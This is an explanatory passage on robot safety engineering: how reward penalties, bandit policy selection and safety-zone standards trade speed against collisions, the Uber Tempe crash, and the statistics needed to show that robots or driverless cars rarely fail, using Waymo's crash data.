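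A designer can also discourage freezing too strongly. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a wheeled service robot to cross a room of simulated pedestrians. The robot gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for hitting a person, hitting a wall or running out of time. When time ran out, though, PPO also added its estimate of future reward. Fewer than 0.5% of runs timed out, but the robot collided with a pedestrian in 4.5% of runs with five people and 17.4% with ten.

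The researchers tried making the robot stop more often by setting its forward speed to zero whenever it might hit someone within a chosen time. The table shows results with ten pedestrians.

| Rule | Success | Pedestrian collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| Stop if contact is possible within 0.5 seconds | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Stop if contact is possible within 1 second | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
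| Stop if contact is possible within 2 seconds | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

The strictest rule made the robot less safe and less useful because the simulated people walked into the robot. They could steer around it but never slowed down for it. Malmir and colleagues say that a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people, so the table is weak evidence against stopping in a hospital. It still shows that a policy trained with unrealistic people may not learn when it should wait.

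Stopping can also make people uncomfortable. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants took a robot's stop as a sign of hesitation and reported more discomfort.

### An operator's dial

Once a robot can gain little more safety without losing typical performance, someone has to choose how to balance the two. One option is to train a single policy with an adjustable risk level, as both Groom et al. and Schneider et al. did. NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) suggests that a robot act very cautiously around small children and move faster in warehouse areas reserved for robots.

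In one study, a real robot travelled 107 metres through a cluttered office. An ordinary policy had five collisions, while the risk-sensitive ones had none or one. A policy trained only at a very cautious level took the longest and wavered from side to side near obstacles. In simulation, making the adjustable policy more cautious reduced both collisions and average return, so the caution setting worked as intended. But every policy still averaged more than 0.15 collisions per run, and the setting can only select among behaviours the robot has learned.

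An operator also needs good evidence about rare harm. On the hospital's slow route, staff would notice the longer deliveries every day but see a collision only about once every 500 days. That might tempt them to adjust the robot to favour speed, and the first sign of the mistake would be a collision, after about five days on average.

### Letting a bandit choose

Zeng and Dixit automate the choice with a bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. Their Go2 robot chooses among PPO and the policies trained on the worst 5% and 25% of runs:

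1. Try each policy once and record its return.
2. For each policy, calculate the average return μ, the variance v and the number of trials N.
3. Give each policy the score
   μ + √(2v ln(3/δ) / N) + 3R ln(3/δ) / N,
   where R is the range of possible returns and δ is a small probability of error that shrinks as trials accumulate.
4. Run the policy with the highest score, update its record and repeat from step 2.

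The last two terms allow for uncertainty. They make the estimate for a policy more favorable when it has few trials or variable returns, so the robot keeps testing it until the evidence is clear.

In seven trials on each surface, the bandit settled on PPO for flat ground and the worst-25% policy for the ramp within 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes. On the grass, it was still choosing almost evenly between those two policies. It had stopped choosing the most cautious policy, which had the highest success rate on grass, because that policy's returns were lower.

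A bandit that maximises average return can therefore undo the caution learned in training. For the hospital robot with C = 100, it would learn to prefer the fast route. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit uses the training reward and does not account for risk during operation or favour safer policies with lower rewards.

Raising the penalty does not fully solve this. Suppose C is 10,000, so that the slow route has the higher average, and the robot has its first collision after about 1,000 fast trips. The collision lowers the fast route's average by 10 points, but it also raises the variance. With δ at 5%, this increases the second term of the score from 0 to about 29. The fast route's score therefore rises by about 19 points, which makes the bandit more likely to try it again. More trips would eventually correct the mistake, but they would also lead to more collisions.

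This behaviour makes sense when a bad trial wastes only a little time. When a bad trial could cause severe harm, it would be safer to let the bandit choose only among policies that have already stayed within a limit on failures.

### Limits set by other people

Someone outside the engineering team can set that limit. Industrial robot cells already work this way. A scanner stops the arm when a person enters a protective field, and engineers calculate the field's minimum size with a standard method. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the required distance as

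S ≥ vt + h(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the robot's speed, t the safety system's reaction time, a the braking rate and m a margin for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach in before detection. The standard sets h, the person's walking speed, at 1.6 metres per second. The first term is the distance the robot moves before it starts to brake. The second is how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the third is the robot's braking distance. With illustrative values of t = 0.2 seconds, a = 5 metres per second squared and m = 0.2 metres, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs a field of 1.14 metres. At 2 metres per second, it needs 1.96 metres.

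A larger field lets the robot move faster but stops it more often as people walk past. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked over several shifts, then calculated how much time the robot would have lost with each permitted field. In one cell, their method shortened the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres while still meeting the requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across two working cells. This is a small sample, but the result suggests that the original settings slowed work more than compliance required.

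Here the standard limits the risk, a safety engineer reviews the proposed field, and productivity matters only in choosing among the remaining options. The researchers could not recruit more than two companies, partly because changing an approved safety design means repeating the risk assessment. For the same reason, a company may knowingly keep a robot cell off the frontier.

For the hospital robot, patients and visitors bear much of the collision risk, while the time saved mainly helps the hospital. That is a reason to involve patients and visitors, or a regulator acting for them, in setting the limit before an operator or a bandit algorithm tunes the robot for speed.

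### Uber's suppressed braking

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen when a design favours smooth ordinary driving. A test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Engineers had designed the system's emergency rules, and it was not acting on a learned reward. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the rules in detail in its accident report.

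The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour (69 km/h).

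The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The design relied on the human operator to step in, but gave no alert when the delay began. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show.

After that second, the system calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

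A rough calculation suggests that the car would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) if it had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency. This assumes that full braking took effect immediately, but the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit, the impact speed would still have been roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour, so removing only the delay before braking would have helped much less.

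A learned reward could produce a similar rule. If a car loses points for every emergency stop, it can score higher by ignoring alarms that are probably false, just as a trained filter may score higher by not intervening when the risk is low. Most of these decisions would make the ride smoother, but ignoring a real alarm could kill someone.

Uber's worry about false alarms was still reasonable, because a sudden stop can injure people, as it did on the Tallinn bus. The better remedy is to reduce false alarms and recognise hazards earlier, which can improve both safety and comfort. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's movement history when the object was reclassified. It also allowed maximum braking to make unavoidable crashes less severe.

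## What it takes to show that a robot rarely fails

A hospital that limits its delivery robot to 1 collision in 10,000 trips has to check that the robot stays within that limit. The hospital can measure the robot's speed on every trip, but estimating its collision rate takes far more trips. After 100 trips, even a robot that takes the faster, riskier route will probably have had no collisions, so the hospital could not tell whether the reward had taught the robot to avoid them.

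### The rule of three

Suppose a robot makes n independent trips, each with the same collision probability p. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true collision rate were above 3/n, the robot would have had less than a 5% chance of having no collisions, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

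| Claim about the hospital robot | Clean trips required | Time at 200 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 trips | 3,000 | 15 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 4 years |

A single collision raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the first claim would then take about 4,700 trips.

Safe robots often fail such a test. A robot that averages one collision per 100,000 trips has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trips without a collision. Even a robot ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

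The rule also assumes that the trips are independent and that nothing important changes. Thousands of night-time trips along an empty corridor provide little evidence about how safe the robot is during visiting hours. If engineers change the reward and retrain the policy, strictly speaking they have to restart the count, because the earlier trips tested a different policy.

### What laboratory trials can support

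Most studies of learned robots run far fewer hardware trials than this. Schneider and colleagues ran seven or eight per setting, and *SEVI* ran 150 final tests per method. Zeng and Dixit's four-legged robot succeeded in all 15 attempts on flat ground, but its true failure rate could still have been as high as 18%. Fifty trials without a failure would lower that upper limit to about 6%, and 500 would lower it to 0.6%.

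This many trials can be enough to detect large differences between robots that fail often. With 50 trials per method, 20 failures against 10 is just about convincing evidence of a difference. But this many trials is too few to detect the difference between the hospital's two routes.

The chance that n test runs all miss the worst 1% of outcomes is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 299 runs. After 299 runs, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that at least 99% of future runs will go no worse than the worst one so far. The engineer still doesn't know how badly the remaining 1% could go, which is the main concern for a robot near people.

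### Sampling error in the tail

Akella and colleagues recommend tail measures for verifying a robot as well as for planning and control. But an estimate of CVaR uses only the runs in the tail. For n runs and a tail fraction α, the typical size of the chance error is about

√{ [s² + (1 − α)(VaR − CVaR)²] / (αn) },

where s is the standard deviation of returns within the tail. The denominator, αn, is the number of runs in the tail, so the error usually grows as the tail shrinks.

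The table shows the error with 800 runs, the number used in Groom and colleagues' picking test, for two illustrative cases. In the first, returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The second is the hospital's fast route with C = 100.

| Tail | Runs in the tail | Error, bell curve | Error, fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% | 160 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Worst 1% | 8 | 1.6 points | 11.2 points |

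Narrowing the tail to 1% makes the error three times larger for the bell curve and 20 times larger for the hospital robot. The robot's error grows more because the estimate averages only the worst eight of 800 trips, so a single collision changes it greatly. The true CVaR of the fast route at 1% is 0. If the 800 trips include no collision, which has a 45% chance of happening, the estimate is 10, the score for a trip without a collision. With one collision it is −2.5, and with two it is −15. Reducing the typical error to 1 point would take about 100,000 trips.

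### Making failures more common in simulation

Simulated trips take little time to run, but most are uneventful. Suppose people step in front of the hospital robot on 1 slow trip in 10,000, and the robot hits them 1 time in 10. A simulator that matched these rates would need to run about 5 million slow trips to produce 50 collisions.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous event more common and gives each occurrence less weight, as Greenberg and colleagues did in training. If someone steps out on half of all simulated trips, 1,000 trips produce about 50 collisions. The simulator has made the event 5,000 times as common as it really is, so each collision counts as 1/5,000. The estimated rate is

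50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1/100,000,

with a typical error of about 14%. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues used a related method, in which simulated traffic learned to create dangerous situations for a real automated car on test tracks. They reported that it sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The correction is only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of the real world. If the tester assumed that people step out on 1 trip in 10,000, but they did so on 1 in 1,000, the true collision rate would be ten times the estimate. The correction also can't account for hazards that the simulator leaves out.

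Engineers can also replay past accidents in simulation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about the accidents people have, but weaker evidence about accidents that only a machine would have, such as pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath the car.

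An adversarial search, such as the one Huck and colleagues ran with a simulated worker, looks for collisions, and each one it finds gives engineers something to fix. It isn't designed to estimate how often the robot fails, and nobody knows how likely it is to reach any given situation. If it finds no collisions, the robot may be safe or the search may be weak.

### Near misses as a stand-in

Near misses are easier to count than collisions. If the hospital robot passed within 10 cm of someone on 1 trip in 100, 3,000 trips over 15 days would include about 30 near misses. If 1 near miss in 1,000 led to a collision, the hospital could then infer a collision rate of 1 in 100,000 trips. But the hospital would need another source for the 1 in 1,000 figure, usually experience with other robots or with people.

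Crash data from driverless cars allow a rough check of this reasoning, using minor injuries as a proxy for serious ones. Among human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, about 1 in 18 injury crashes causes a serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes up to June 2026. At the human ratio, about ten of those would have been serious, but about three were.

In this case the stand-in made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but the error could go the other way. A distance penalty might halve near misses without preventing any of the collisions that happen when glare blinds the camera. Someone who counted near misses would then think the robot had become twice as safe. A near-miss count is therefore less trustworthy when the reward penalises near misses.

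### Combining simulated and real runs

Some statistical methods use a few real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. The engineer recreates each real run in the simulator and compares the results:

real failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result),

where a result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from many simulated runs and the second from the matched pairs. The method assumes that the pairs are representative of the conditions in which the robot will work, though the simulator can be biased.

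Apurva Badithela and colleagues reported in 2025 that a method of this kind needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials to estimate the average performance of robot-arm policies. The saving depends on how closely simulated and real results correlate from run to run. With a correlation of 0.5, even a large number of simulated runs can replace at most about a quarter of the real ones.

For very rare failures, simulation may not reduce the number of real trials needed. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 hospital trips, each matched with a simulated trip, and no collision occurs in either set. By the rule of three, the real and simulated results could still differ on up to 3 in 1,000 trips. The upper bound on the real collision rate is then the simulated rate plus 0.3 percentage points, which is no better than the bound from the 1,000 real trips alone.

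### Evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars have the largest operating record of any robots that could seriously injure people. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives their crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
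| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In the last row, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes over the same distance, against Waymo's three. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the benchmark's injury crash rate upward to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

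Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They read accounts of 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal regulator, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

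The choice of human benchmark can affect the comparison more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who average over the whole urban area and don't correct for unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still about half the lower figure, though the definitions and years don't match exactly.

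### What the critics say

Teoh and colleagues caution that a car with fewer crashes than human drivers is not necessarily "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

Empty cars also affect injury figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from all US operators that exceeded a severity threshold. Of the driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the crashes involving human-driven cars. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Being empty affects how severe a crash is, and explains less of the difference in how often cars crash. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its crashes with airbag deployment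 fell by about as much as its injury crashes.

A third dispute is about deaths. David Zipper argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the reduction in serious crashes is too large to dismiss. The injury figures support that reply, but fatal crashes are much rarer.

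In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman applied the rule of three to driverless cars. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars must drive about 300 million miles without one to show that they are no worse. Koopman estimated that this would take Waymo about 20 years at 50,000 rides a week. By March 2026, however, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 300 million in under a year and a half (Waymo, 2026).

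The distance also depends on the benchmark. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so the rule of three requires only 136 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 215 million miles, and two would raise it to about 286 million. By this benchmark, Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough if they included no more than one fatal crash. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about them.

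Koopman's calculation also assumes, generously, that software updates never introduce new defects. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. If one release ran for a month at 4 million miles a week without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be about 0.17 per million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 0.21. Waymo therefore uses tests to judge whether each release is safe enough before it goes out, and crash rates as a later check.

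Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so their records are harder to interpret. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that incident counts reflect both how a system behaves and how much it drives. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that met their standard, fewer than Waymo's 64, but could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

### What crash data reveal about the objective

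Crash data can show which mistakes a car rarely makes. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. Among more severe rear-end crashes across all operators, Jang found that the driverless car was behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was in front. Human drivers are behind as often as they are in front.

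This pattern fits an objective that heavily penalises hitting whatever is ahead, but it also fits a car that brakes so abruptly that others hit it from behind. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the next one hits it.

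Engineers can't infer a robot's reward function from its crash rate. The hospital robot takes the slow route for any penalty between about 2,020 and 800,000 points, so its collision record would be the same across that range. A car's crash rate also depends on its sensors, speed limits, safety filters and the roads it uses. To isolate the effect of the reward, engineers would have to run otherwise identical cars with different rewards, and few cities would allow the cars with the worse reward on their streets.

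Crash counts miss some harms. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so the comparison would leave out injuries like those on the Tallinn bus unless the bus touched the car.

A low overall rate can also hide a specific fault, just as a high average return can. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, especially when the incidents endanger schoolchildren. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Separate figures for each kind of victim would help find specific faults, but they take longer to accumulate. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists in their data up to 2024,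 so the rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. With five times as many miles, Waymo now reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than human drivers. A fault that appeared only around school buses would take even longer to show up in the totals.
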